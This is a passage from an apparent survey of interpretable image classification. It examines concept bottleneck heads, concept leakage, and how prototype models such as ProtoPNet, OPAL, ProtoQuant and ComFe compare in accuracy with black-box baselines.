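So logistic regression could reproduce any of these classifiers, and it could also weight concepts unequally. The accuracies are consistent with this. Both heads received scores from the same frozen concept predictor. Derm7pt contains pictures of skin lesions, and RIVAL10 contains pictures of ten kinds of everyday object.

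| Dataset | Logistic regression | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Derm7pt | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| RIVAL10 | 99.2% | 99.0% |

Weighting concepts equally seems to help when the scores are wrong. Zhang and colleagues moved up to half of each test picture's concept scores to the wrong side of 0.5, and the distance head stayed more accurate than logistic regression on all three datasets. They suggest that errors in heavily weighted concepts hurt a linear head more. The distance head is also less sensitive to corrections, so a person has to correct slightly more concepts to change a wrong prediction.

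The distance also indicates how uncertain a classification is. Zhang and colleagues use held-out pictures to choose a distance threshold, then return every class whose prototype lies within it. This set should contain the true class at least 95% of the time if the held-out and new pictures are comparable. On the birds, however, 53.3% of the sets were empty, so at most 46.7% can have contained the right species. For logistic regression, 29.5% of the sets were empty, which puts the limit at 70.5%. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy on the birds was much lower on test pictures than on training pictures, so the threshold was probably too tight for new ones.

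### Sums of concept vectors in a hierarchy

A concept bottleneck model normally needs concept labels for its training pictures. CLIP, a pair of networks that places pictures and short texts in a shared latent space, can remove this need because each concept already has a vector there. Some methods write a picture's vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. A standard procedure picks the concept vector that best matches the direction of the picture's vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what remains.

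This procedure may describe a cat as both an animal and a vehicle. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, rule that out by arranging the concepts in a tree and allowing only steps from a concept to one of its children. They average the CLIP vectors of each class's training pictures to get the vectors for the leaves, and average the children to get each parent. The sum then uses differences between a child and its parent:

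cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

Each term is a class vector minus the vector of its parent class, if it has one, because with the full class vectors the shortest description of a cat would be just "cat". Suppose animal is (4, 0, 0), mammal is (4, 2, 0) and cat is (4, 2, 1). The three terms are then (4, 0, 0) for animal, (0, 2, 0) for mammal minus animal, and (0, 0, 1) for cat minus mammal. A picture at (4.4, 1.8, 0.7) is the sum of 1.1 times the first term, 0.9 times the second and 0.7 times the third. A linear head predicts the class from these weights.

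In the example, each difference is perpendicular to its parent, so adding a more specific concept doesn't change the component along the general one. Nguyen and colleagues found that this nearly holds for CLIP vectors of ImageNet pictures. They also prove that a tree with L levels and b children per node needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions to satisfy their geometric conditions. The ImageNet hierarchy has 14 levels and up to 25 children per node, so it needs at least 38 dimensions, well below the 768 that CLIP vectors have. A wrong choice near the top of the tree would make the choices below it wrong too, so the search keeps up to 32 candidate paths on ImageNet and finally chooses the one that leaves the smallest remainder.

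The method recovered the correct path more reliably than the standard procedure and a concept bottleneck model, at similar classification accuracy, on ImageNet, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. It was also the most accurate of the interpretable methods when trained on only 12 or 25 pictures per ImageNet class.

The path is a weaker explanation than it looks, because the hierarchy alone determines which paths lead to the predicted class. A plain nearest-class classifier could look up a valid path for any class it predicted, without finding fur or whiskers in the picture. More informative concepts would have to come from the difference vectors, which have no ready-made names. Nguyen and colleagues searched for short texts near each one and had GPT-5, a language model, summarise them. For the step from bear to polar bear, the summary was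 "thick matte white fur blending with snow", although one of the nearest texts was "White cue ball".

### CHOQOLATE

CLIP also gives a concept score that is easy to compute, the similarity between a picture's vector and a word's vector. These scores tend to rise together. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) observe that a picture showing only a cat's face raises the score for "tail", because the scores for hair, muzzle and tail are strongly correlated. Concept Whitening would remove such correlations, whereas CHOQOLATE keeps them and merges related concepts into eight nodes.

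The model rescales every concept score to lie between 0 and 1. Each node then combines the scores u with a formula known as a 2-additive Choquet integral:

node = Σ a_j u_j + Σ [b_jl min(u_j, u_l) + c_jl max(u_j, u_l)]

where the second sum runs over all pairs of concepts. The weights a, b and c are never negative and add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts score high, while one high score is enough for the maximum. A second layer of the same kind turns the eight node values into class scores.

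Suppose a node uses only two concepts, "ear", with a score of 0.8, and "muzzle", with a score of 0.6. The ear score has a weight of 0.4, the muzzle score 0.2, and the maximum of the two scores the remaining 0.4. The node's value is 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.76. Kazmierczak and colleagues measure how much a concept matters to the node by adding half the weight of each pair that includes the concept to the concept's own weight, which gives 0.6 for the ear and 0.4 for the muzzle.

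The model learns which concepts to merge in each node without being given the groupings. It computes the weights with a softmax, so the training signal for each weight is proportional to the weight itself, and weights that fall close to zero stop changing. In one node, "train" gained weight first and related concepts did so later.

Kazmierczak and colleagues compared CHOQOLATE with four other concept-based methods, all limited to eight intermediate values, over 20 runs. The Gini index here measures how unevenly a node's weights are spread across concepts, from 0 when all concepts have equal weight to nearly 1 when a single concept has all the weight. The columns for the other methods give the best result among the four.

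| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Best other accuracy | Gini index | Best other Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, dogs and cars | 3 | 95.1% | 96.7% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| MonumAI (building styles) | 4 | 68.9% | 58.1% | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| COCO (types of place) | 6 | 64.2% | 56.9% | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 | 34.2% | 35.8% | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The nodes are much easier to read than those of the other methods. For the birds, the Gini index is the same as if each node split its weight equally among four of the 226 concepts. But eight such nodes can use only about 32 concepts to separate 200 species, which lowers the accuracy. The exact accuracy for the birds is uncertain, because in an appendix experiment with the standard settings it was 54.6% for the same 200 species. With 20 species, accuracy in that experiment was 88.5%.

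Because no weight is negative, deleting a concept has a predictable effect. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, where the type of bird matches the type of background in 95% of the training pictures. Setting the weights of the nine background concepts to zero raised accuracy from 84.6% to 89.5%. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 46.5% to 68.3%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs. On CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender, accuracy on the worst group rose from 23.9% to 37.8%, although an established method that retrains the model using group labels reached 47.2%.

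Because the weights are non-negative, an explanation also cannot include the absence of a concept, such as a car's lack of ears. Each pair of concepts has its own weight, so a node for 226 concepts has 51,076 weights, which makes vocabularies of tens of thousands of words impractical.

### Leakage

A concept score leaks if it carries information about the class that the named concept doesn't contain. Suppose two species both have curved beaks, but the model gives "curved beak" a score of 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. The head can use this score to distinguish the species. An explanation that cites the curved beak would be misleading, because both species have one.

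*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty about the class y, c is the set of true concepts and ĉ is the set of predicted scores. The formula measures how much the scores reduce the uncertainty that remains once the true concepts are known. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduces a leakage measure for each concept, which compares how much the predicted and true values reduce the uncertainty about the class. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) expresses this measure as a fraction of the total uncertainty about the class. If the two curved-beaked species are the only classes and are equally common, the leakage is 1, because the leaky score removes all the uncertainty and the true value removes none.

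Scores can also leak information about each other. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this inter-concept leakage, to distinguish it from leakage about the class.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify bird species using only the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified the correct species for 37.5% of photographs, while reported accuracies for widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. Zhang and colleagues' two heads each reach about 76%, twice the accuracy that the annotated concepts seem to allow. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because a single annotator marked each photograph and made mistakes, and because a graded score can record visible detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

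The usual training labels make leakage more likely. Most studies give every picture of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote, so a picture is labelled with a leg colour even if the bird's legs are hidden. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match the annotations of individual pictures only 82% of the time. A model that scores well above 82% on the shared labels must be inferring some concepts from the species instead of detecting them in the picture.

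Next, they looked for how the extra information gets into the concept scores. They trained a separate classifier to predict the species from a model's frozen concept scores, and it reached 72% accuracy with a standard ResNet50 backbone. With a backbone whose features each depend on one small patch of the picture, it reached 43%, close to what the annotations support. Most of the extra information therefore came from outside the patch. Training the concept scores to help predict the species raised the species accuracy again but made the concepts less accurate.

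*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the picture or its class, so a model that still classifies well must be passing class information some other way. The label-free concept bottleneck model, which takes its concepts from CLIP without human labels, leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

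### Remedies and their cost

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the head uses it, which removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. Alshami and colleagues confirm that graded scores leak more than rounded ones, but rounding often lowers accuracy and makes training harder. Rounded scores can also still leak. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to give 200 species different codes, and Saralajew and colleagues point out that the shared labels give every species its own code, so a model can recognise the species first and then fill in the matching answers.

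Training the concept predictor without the class loss, as in sequential training, removes one cause of leakage. Alshami and colleagues report that more accurate concept predictions also reduce it. A model that sees only small patches can't use information from the rest of the picture, but with shared labels, Saralajew and colleagues' local model still used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail.

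Concept embedding models replace each concept's single score with a vector, which raises accuracy but weakens the bottleneck. Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct these models' predictions from the scores that a user sees. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a class leakage of 0.098 for such a model, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, in a single training run. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, but that is because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model predicts the class from its concepts.

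Leakage also undermines interventions. If the score for "curved beak" partly encodes the species, the head has learned to use it as evidence of the species, so a person who corrects the score after looking at the beak changes that evidence too. Still, some researchers defend a certain amount of leakage. Saralajew and colleagues agree with an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that a model may need extra information to be accurate when the named concepts don't cover everything that separates the classes. The bird concepts are incomplete in this way, so a model that uses no unnamed features would be much less accurate.

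## Measured accuracy against black-box networks

The apparent loss of accuracy from using concept vectors depends as much on the matched baseline as on the model. Two papers from 2026 report baseline accuracies that differ by up to 17 percentage points for the same backbone and dataset.

### ProtoPNet's first comparison

For the 2019 conference version of their paper, Chen and colleagues trained six backbones, each both as a ProtoPNet and with an ordinary head. Both versions used the same photographs from CUB-200-2011, cropped to the bird using the dataset's bounding boxes. The figures are averages over three runs.

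| Backbone | Black box | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the black-box baseline on the two VGG networks, which had the weakest baselines, and less accurate on the other four, for an average drop of 0.8 points. Its accuracy varied by 4.1 points across the backbones, compared with 7.7 for the black boxes, so whether it beat the baseline depended largely on how accurate the baseline was. On Stanford Cars, Chen and colleagues report a drop in accuracy of at most 3%.

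ProtoPNet was 4.4 to 5.8 percentage points less accurate on whole photographs of birds than on cropped ones. On whole photographs, it reached 72.7% with VGG-19, 74.4% with DenseNet-121 and 75.7% with DenseNet-161. Cropping tells the model where the bird is, which it would not know in ordinary use unless a person or another program found the bird first.

Chen and colleagues raised accuracy to 80.8% on whole photographs and 84.8% on cropped ones by adding up the logits of three ProtoPNets with different backbones. They describe the latter figure as on par with some of the best networks of the time, such as B-CNN, a black box that reached 85.1% on cropped birds. But B-CNN was a single model, and the comparison doesn't include three ordinary networks combined in the same way. Combining networks usually helps black boxes too, so the 84.8% is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using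 prototypes. The combined explanation is also three times as long, with 30 prototypes per species.

### Two comparisons from 2026

OPAL, which fixes its prototypes before training, and ProtoQuant, which learns a codebook for a frozen backbone, have both been tested extensively against baselines. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL with nine backbones on five datasets and averaged each result over three runs. OPAL was more accurate than its baseline in 37 of the 45 tests, equally accurate in two and less accurate in six. Its average gain was 2.9 points, and its largest loss was 1.0 point.

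The gains average 7.6 points on cars and 4.5 on birds, but only 1.1 on pets, 1.1 on dogs and 0.4 on flowers. Several of the differences on the last three datasets are no larger than the variation between runs. For instance, with ResNet-50 on dogs, OPAL scored 81.0% (standard deviation 0.7) and the baseline scored 81.3% (standard deviation 0.3).

Janusz and colleagues tested ProtoQuant on three backbones and four datasets. It was less accurate than its baseline in seven of the 12 tests, equal in two and more accurate in three, for an average loss of about a quarter of a point. The worst result was a loss of 2.0 points with ResNet-50 on birds, and the best was a gain of 2.6 with the same backbone on flowers.

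OPAL therefore appears to be more accurate than a black-box network, and ProtoQuant slightly less accurate. Comparing the two papers' figures on the backbones and datasets they share gives a different result.

| Backbone and dataset | OPAL's baseline | OPAL | ProtoQuant's baseline | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, birds | 84.2% | 85.6% | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, cars | 87.8% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
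| ConvNeXt-Tiny, dogs | 85.3% | 86.9% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, flowers | 95.6% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 72.6% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, cars | 71.9% | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-50, dogs | 81.3% | 81.0% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50, flowers | 92.8% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.4% |

If each paper's results were compared with the other paper's baselines, OPAL would score below the baseline in all eight comparisons and ProtoQuant would score above it in all eight. On birds with ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL's 85.6% is 1.4 points above its own baseline and 2.8 points below ProtoQuant's. With ResNet-50 on cars, the two baselines differ by 17.1 points, which is more than any gain or loss in either paper.

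Each comparison is still matched, because the model and its baseline share a backbone and training images. But the baseline can be weak if the shared training procedure suits the new head better than the ordinary one, and the comparison will then favour the new head.

### Why the baselines differ

Both groups used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and backbones pretrained on ImageNet, so neither resolution nor pretraining data explains the gap. Pretraining data can matter a great deal for birds, however. In the ProtoPNeXt study, a tuned ProtoPNet reached 86.4% with a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist's photographs of living species. This is 13.8 points above the black-box ResNet-50 of Carretero and colleagues, although tuning must account for part of the difference.

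Cropping does not seem to explain why the baselines differ on birds and dogs. Carretero and colleagues cropped these images to the animal, which should have raised their accuracy, but their baselines are lower than those of Janusz and colleagues, who mention only the random crops routine in training.

Some of the gap may come from how each group used its images. When a dataset had no official validation set, Carretero and colleagues held out a fifth of the training images to choose the best point in training, so their models learned from fewer examples. Janusz and colleagues picked the version of each model with the highest validation accuracy and also report accuracy on the validation subset. If these are the same images, their figures are slightly too high, for the same reason that applies to ProtoPNet's published code.

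The training recipe is the most likely cause of the rest. Carretero and colleagues trained every model for 30 epochs at one fixed learning rate, whatever the backbone, dataset or head. Janusz and colleagues searched for a good learning rate, lowered it gradually during training and used stronger augmentation, including methods that blend two training pictures into one. They don't describe separately how they trained the baseline backbones, so that recipe may have differed.

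Carretero and colleagues' results give another sign that their recipe didn't suit the ordinary head. As a black box, ConvNeXt-Base scored lower than ConvNeXt-Tiny on birds (82.1% against 84.2%) and much lower on cars (82.1% against 87.8%), although it has about three times as many parameters. With OPAL's head, the larger network scored higher on both datasets. OPAL also tended to gain most where the baseline was poor. On cars, the four backbones with baselines below 77% gained between 10.1 and 12.4 points, while the two with baselines above 85% gained 2.5 and 3.5.

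OPAL's head may make a backbone easier to train, but a black box could have most of the same benefit. One variant of OPAL keeps the fixed anchors but averages over positions, without competition or a maximum. Its predictions don't rest on particular patches, so it is close to an ordinary head with fixed class vectors. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, its accuracy averaged 90.1% over the five datasets, compared with 90.3% for OPAL and 88.8% for the baseline. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from the fixed anchors, without the parts of the design that tie a prediction to image regions.

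The photographs and breed labels in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the pretraining data of an ImageNet backbone may include many of the test images and their breeds. This inflates accuracy for both the black box and the prototype model, so it affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between the two. It may favour methods such as ProtoQuant that leave the backbone frozen, since fine-tuning can overwrite some of what the backbone learned about dogs in pretraining.

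### Scores copied between papers

Most papers also compare their model with earlier prototype models, but they often copy the earlier scores instead of retraining those models, and so compare them with a baseline from a different study. The table shows the effect on five models with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, tested on birds. PIP-Net (2023) first learns parts without class labels. LucidPPN (2025) separates colour from shape and texture. MCPNet, which Wang, Wang and Chiu introduced in 2024, learns concept prototypes at several levels of the backbone, and a prototype need not represent a single part of the object.

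| Model | Accuracy | Against OPAL's baseline (84.2%) | Against ProtoQuant's baseline (88.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | 87.6% | +3.4 | −0.8 |
| OPAL | 85.6% | +1.4 | −2.8 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | +0.1 | −4.1 |
| MCPNet | 83.5% | −0.7 | −4.9 |
| LucidPPN | 81.5% | −2.7 | −6.9 |

MCPNet scores almost the same as its baseline in one paper and nearly five points lower in the other. Neither gap measures the accuracy lost by using MCPNet, because neither baseline went through MCPNet's training procedure. The ranking of the five models is also doubtful, because ProtoQuant started from a backbone that already scored 88.4% and nobody has tested the other four heads on that backbone.

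Comparisons that use copied scores can also mix backbones. Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell (2024), in *ComFe*, name the backbone behind each older score. On birds, ProtoPNet's 79.2%, ProtoTree's 82.2% and ProtoPShare's 74.7% come from ResNet-34, and ProtoPool's 85.5% comes from ResNet-50. Carretero and colleagues list the same four figures as differences from their ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline, which puts ProtoPNet 5.0 points behind. ProtoPNet was 3.1 points behind its own ResNet-34 baseline, and it would be 6.6 points ahead of Carretero and colleagues' ResNet-50 baseline, despite its smaller backbone.

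Peng and colleagues reported a drop in ProtoPNet's accuracy on cars after projection, from 89.9% to 86.1%, but this comparison, like the one on birds, may also mix two backbones. Mannix and colleagues list 86.1% as ProtoPNet's published figure with ResNet-34.

Some scores differ between papers. Mannix and colleagues report 88.9% accuracy for ProtoPool on cars with ResNet-50, while Janusz and colleagues report 91.6%. ProtoPFormer, a prototype model for vision transformers, reaches 91.0% on cars with the DeiT-Small backbone in the first paper and 90.1% in the second. These differences are as large as many of the improvements claimed for new models.

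ProtoViT, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, also brings part prototypes to vision transformers and fine-tunes the backbone. Janusz and colleagues list its accuracy with DeiT-Small as 85.4% on birds and 91.8% on cars. Their black-box DeiT-Small scores 86.9% and 89.9%, so ProtoViT appears to be 1.5 points less accurate on birds and 1.9 points more accurate on cars. This comparison has the same weakness, since the ProtoViT scores and the baselines come from different training runs.

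### ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test for part prototypes because its classes have little in common. A beak prototype helps to separate 200 bird species but doesn't help to tell a clock from a hat. ProtoPNet would also need 10,000 prototypes at ten per class. Janusz and colleagues tested ProtoQuant on ImageNet alongside InfoDisent, which Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor introduced in 2024. Like ProtoQuant, InfoDisent keeps the backbone frozen. It tries to disentangle the information in the backbone's latent vectors, and its prototypes need not correspond to any training patch.

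| Backbone | Black box | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | 67.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | 82.80% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70% | 80.13% | 79.20% |

ProtoQuant is 3.0 points less accurate than the black box with ResNet-50, 1.3 points with ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 points with the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It makes 16% more mistakes than the black box on ResNet-50, about 1,500 more among the 50,000 validation pictures, but only 3% more on ViT-B/16. The baseline for ViT-B/16 is slightly weaker than usual. A standard ViT classifies from one extra vector that summarises the picture, but ProtoQuant needs patch vectors, so Janusz and colleagues gave their ViT a head that averages those instead. The standard version scores 81.07%, and the loss compared with it would be 0.9 points.

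InfoDisent nearly matches ProtoQuant with ConvNeXt-Large but loses 13 points with ResNet-50. Part of that loss may come from the backbone. Janusz and colleagues give a range over several runs for ProtoQuant but not for InfoDisent, so they probably took InfoDisent's scores from the original paper by Struski and colleagues, who may have started from a weaker ResNet-50.

OPAL scores 76.1% on ImageNet, against 76.7% for its ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline. The baseline is again suspiciously low, so the 0.6-point loss is less impressive than it looks. ConvNeXt-Tiny beats ResNet-50 on every fine-grained dataset in both papers, yet here it is about four points below the ResNet-50 of Janusz and colleagues. The weights were already trained on ImageNet, and the additional 30 epochs seem not to have improved them. On three smaller datasets outside fine-grained classification, OPAL gained 0.3 points on Caltech-101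 (everyday objects), 2.3 on SUN-397 (scenes) and 2.8 on DTD-47 (textures).

### IDEAL: whole pictures as prototypes

A foundation model is a network trained on a very large general collection of pictures and reused for many tasks. If its latent space already places similar pictures close together, a prototype classifier might need no further training of the backbone. Angelov, Kangin and Zhang tested the simplest version of this idea in *IDEAL*. They ran the training pictures of each class through a frozen vision transformer, grouped the resulting vectors with k-means and kept the cluster centres as prototypes. A new picture gets the class of the nearest prototype by Euclidean distance. The prototypes represent whole pictures, and there are a tenth as many of them as training pictures, so the model resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier that stores fewer vectors.

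The next table compares this classifier with the same transformer after ordinary fine-tuning. CIFAR-10 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-100, but only 10 classes. The last column gives the result when Angelov and colleagues fine-tuned the backbone before clustering its vectors.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned black box | Prototypes, frozen backbone | Prototypes, fine-tuned backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
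| CIFAR-10 | 98.51% | 95.59% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.29% | 79.12% | 90.48% |

Prototypes on the frozen backbone lose 2.9 points of accuracy with 10 classes and 11.2 points with 100. After fine-tuning, they lose none. The loss therefore comes from leaving the backbone unchanged, not from replacing an ordinary head with the nearest prototype. The frozen version needed 925 seconds of training on CIFAR-10 instead of 16,220.

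Angelov and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, prototypes chosen at random from the training pictures did as well as cluster centres on CIFAR-10, with 98.56% accuracy. On the frozen backbone, random prototypes were worse than cluster centres by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. Neural collapse during fine-tuning would explain why random prototypes catch up, because any member of a very tight cluster can stand for its class, and the particular prototype that a user sees then hardly matters to the prediction.

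When Angelov and colleagues replaced each cluster centre with the nearest real training picture, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the frozen backbone fell from 95.59% to 94.04%. A vote among the nine nearest prototypes raised it to 95.34%, but each explanation then included nine pictures.

The backbone matters far more than any of these choices. With VGG-16, an older network, the best frozen version was 16.6 points behind the best fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.9 points for the transformer.

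### A test with misleading marks

Frozen backbones have an advantage when the training pictures contain a false clue. Angelov and colleagues used a five-species version of CUB-200-2011 in which other researchers had painted coloured squares onto the training pictures of three species. For example, every training picture of a crested auklet has a blue square, but the test pictures have no squares. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100.

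| Classifier (vision transformer) | Original birds | Birds with squares in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned black box | 93.9 | 69.1 |
| Prototypes, fine-tuned backbone | 92.9 | 66.6 |
| Prototypes, frozen backbone | 90.7 | 80.7 |

On the original pictures, the prototypes with a frozen backbone are 3.3 points behind the black box, but with the squares they are 11.6 points ahead. Fine-tuning made the backbone rely on the squares, whereas the frozen backbone's weights did not change, so it could not learn to do this. The prototypes themselves gave no protection, since with a fine-tuned backbone they did at least as badly as the black box. Angelov and colleagues did not test an ordinary linear head on the frozen backbone, which might be equally robust to the squares.

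### ComFe: comparing components of a picture

ComFe, the model of Mannix and colleagues, still compares parts but also uses a frozen backbone, DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The backbone produces hundreds of patch vectors per picture, many of them nearly identical. A small transformer first condenses all of these into five vectors, each representing one component of the picture. On birds, one component regularly covers the head, another the wings and tail, a third the body, and the last two the background.

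ComFe then compares the five component vectors with learned prototypes by cosine similarity, which gives each component a probability for each class. Each class has three prototypes, and there are as many background prototypes as class prototypes in total, for parts of the image that are uninformative about the class. A patch's probability for a class is the average of the components' probabilities, weighted by how well the patch matches each component. Suppose a patch belongs 90% to the wing component and 10% to the body component, and the probability of species A is 0.95 for the wing and 0.50 for the body. The patch then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905 for species A. The score for a class is its highest probability in any patch.

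Mannix and colleagues compare ComFe with a linear head on the same frozen backbone, using results that DINOv2's developers published. The table shows the smallest and largest of the three backbones they tested, with 21 million and 300 million parameters. FGVC Aircraft contains photographs of 100 types of aeroplane.

| Dataset | Linear head, small | ComFe, small | Linear head, large | ComFe, large |
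|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.1% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 81.6% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 74.0% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 88.1% | 87.6% | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| Oxford Pets | 95.1% | 94.6% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| Oxford Flowers | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

ComFe is more accurate than the linear head on vehicles and ImageNet and less accurate on birds, pets and flowers. It also leads on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of food photographs, but by at most 0.3 points with the large backbone. The small ComFe also does better than the linear head on altered or unusually difficult pictures of ImageNet classes. On natural photographs that ordinary networks often misclassify, it reaches 26.4%, compared with 18.9% for the linear head. With the large backbone, this lead shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.0.

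ComFe adds 8 million parameters to the small backbone and 57 million to the large one, most of them in the transformer that computes the components. A linear head for 200 classes on the small backbone needs well under a million. Some of ComFe's lead may therefore come from its extra trainable parameters, and a black-box head of the same size would be a better baseline. The transformer also weakens the explanation, because a person can follow how the components are compared with prototypes but not how the components are computed.

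ComFe's losses on birds may have to do with its background prototypes. Mannix and colleagues observe that one of them matches the heads of many bird species, so the model treats the head as uninformative. Heads often carry the marks that distinguish species, and a linear classifier on a vector for the whole image can still use those marks.

Foundation models have made prototype models more accurate mainly because they improve any classifier built on them. ComFe reaches 87.6% on birds, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34, a backbone of almost the same size as ComFe's. ComFe's better backbone explains the whole difference, since even a linear head on it reaches 88.1%.

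### Endoscopy

The most closely matched comparison is in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026), which gave four classifiers identical vectors from a frozen vision transformer, so only the head differed. The classifiers had to separate normal from abnormal images of the digestive tract in two collections. KID contains images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera, and Kvasir-v2 contains images from conventional endoscopy.

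Their prototype method clusters the patch vectors of normal and abnormal pictures separately. It rates a new patch's similarity to each prototype as "low", "medium" or "high", and turns these ratings into rules such as "if the similarity to this abnormal prototype is high and the similarity to that normal prototype is low, the patch is abnormal". A picture counts as abnormal if at least half of its 196 patches do. The other three heads were a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a kernel SVM, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. They used the same vote among patches.

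The scores are AUCs for ranking abnormal images above normal ones. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis used two backbones that others had pretrained, one on ImageNet and one on GastroNet-5M, a large collection of endoscopy images.

| Collection and pretraining | Prototype rules | Linear head | Kernel SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KID, GastroNet-5M | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| KID, ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
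| Kvasir-v2, GastroNet-5M | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Kvasir-v2, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

With endoscopy pretraining, the prototype rules match the black boxes on Kvasir-v2 and fall 0.03 short on KID. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis call this no significant loss, but 0.03 is three times the variation between runs. With ImageNet pretraining, the rules lose 0.03 to 0.07. The SVM does equally well or slightly better with that backbone, so the backbone's latent space must contain the information about abnormal tissue, but not in an arrangement that lets distance to a few prototypes pick it out.

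A third task, marking which patches show a polyp, gave the same pattern. The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the marked and true regions and has a maximum of 1. With endoscopy pretraining, the prototype rules scored 0.81, while the linear head and the SVM both scored 0.84. With ImageNet pretraining, the prototype rules scored 0.63 and the other two both scored 0.71.

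More prototypes might close the gap on KID. In a separate experiment with the endoscopy backbone, the rules' AUC rose from 0.78 with five prototypes per class to 0.85 with 15, above the black boxes' 0.83. But Vasilakakis and Iakovidis give 0.80 as the main result for the same vectors and don't explain the difference.

The black boxes in this test are also at a disadvantage. During training, every patch of an abnormal picture counts as abnormal, even if the lesion covers only a small part of the picture. The vote then labels a picture abnormal only if at least half of its patches look abnormal. A black-box head that classifies the whole picture at once would avoid both problems and might score higher on KID. The figures show the accuracy lost by using the prototype rules within this procedure, and the loss compared with the best available black box could be greater.

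## Whether interpretability has to cost accuracy

Some prototype models score below their black-box baselines and others score above them, so the measurements alone don't show whether a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. There is a short argument, which doesn't depend on data, that it is.

### The subset argument

Suppose a person could sort all the classifiers under consideration into interpretable ones and the rest. The interpretable ones are a subset of the whole, so the best of them can't be better than the best overall. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, write this as

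R*(H) ≤ R*(H_I)

where H is the full set, H_I is the interpretable subset, and R* is the lowest error rate on new data that any classifier in the set achieves. The inequality holds whatever "interpretable" means, because it uses only the fact that one set contains the other.

However, it concerns the best possible classifier, which training rarely finds. Training chooses a classifier using a limited number of examples, so the chosen classifier's error has two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error rate of any classifier in the set, and the estimation error is the extra error from choosing a worse one. A constraint can never lower the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error, because a smaller set gives training fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. The table shows an invented example.

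| Training data | Error, any classifier | Error, interpretable only |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 10% | 12% |
| Plentiful | 10% + 2% = 12% | 12% + 1% = 13% |
| Scarce | 10% + 8% = 18% | 12% + 4% = 16% |

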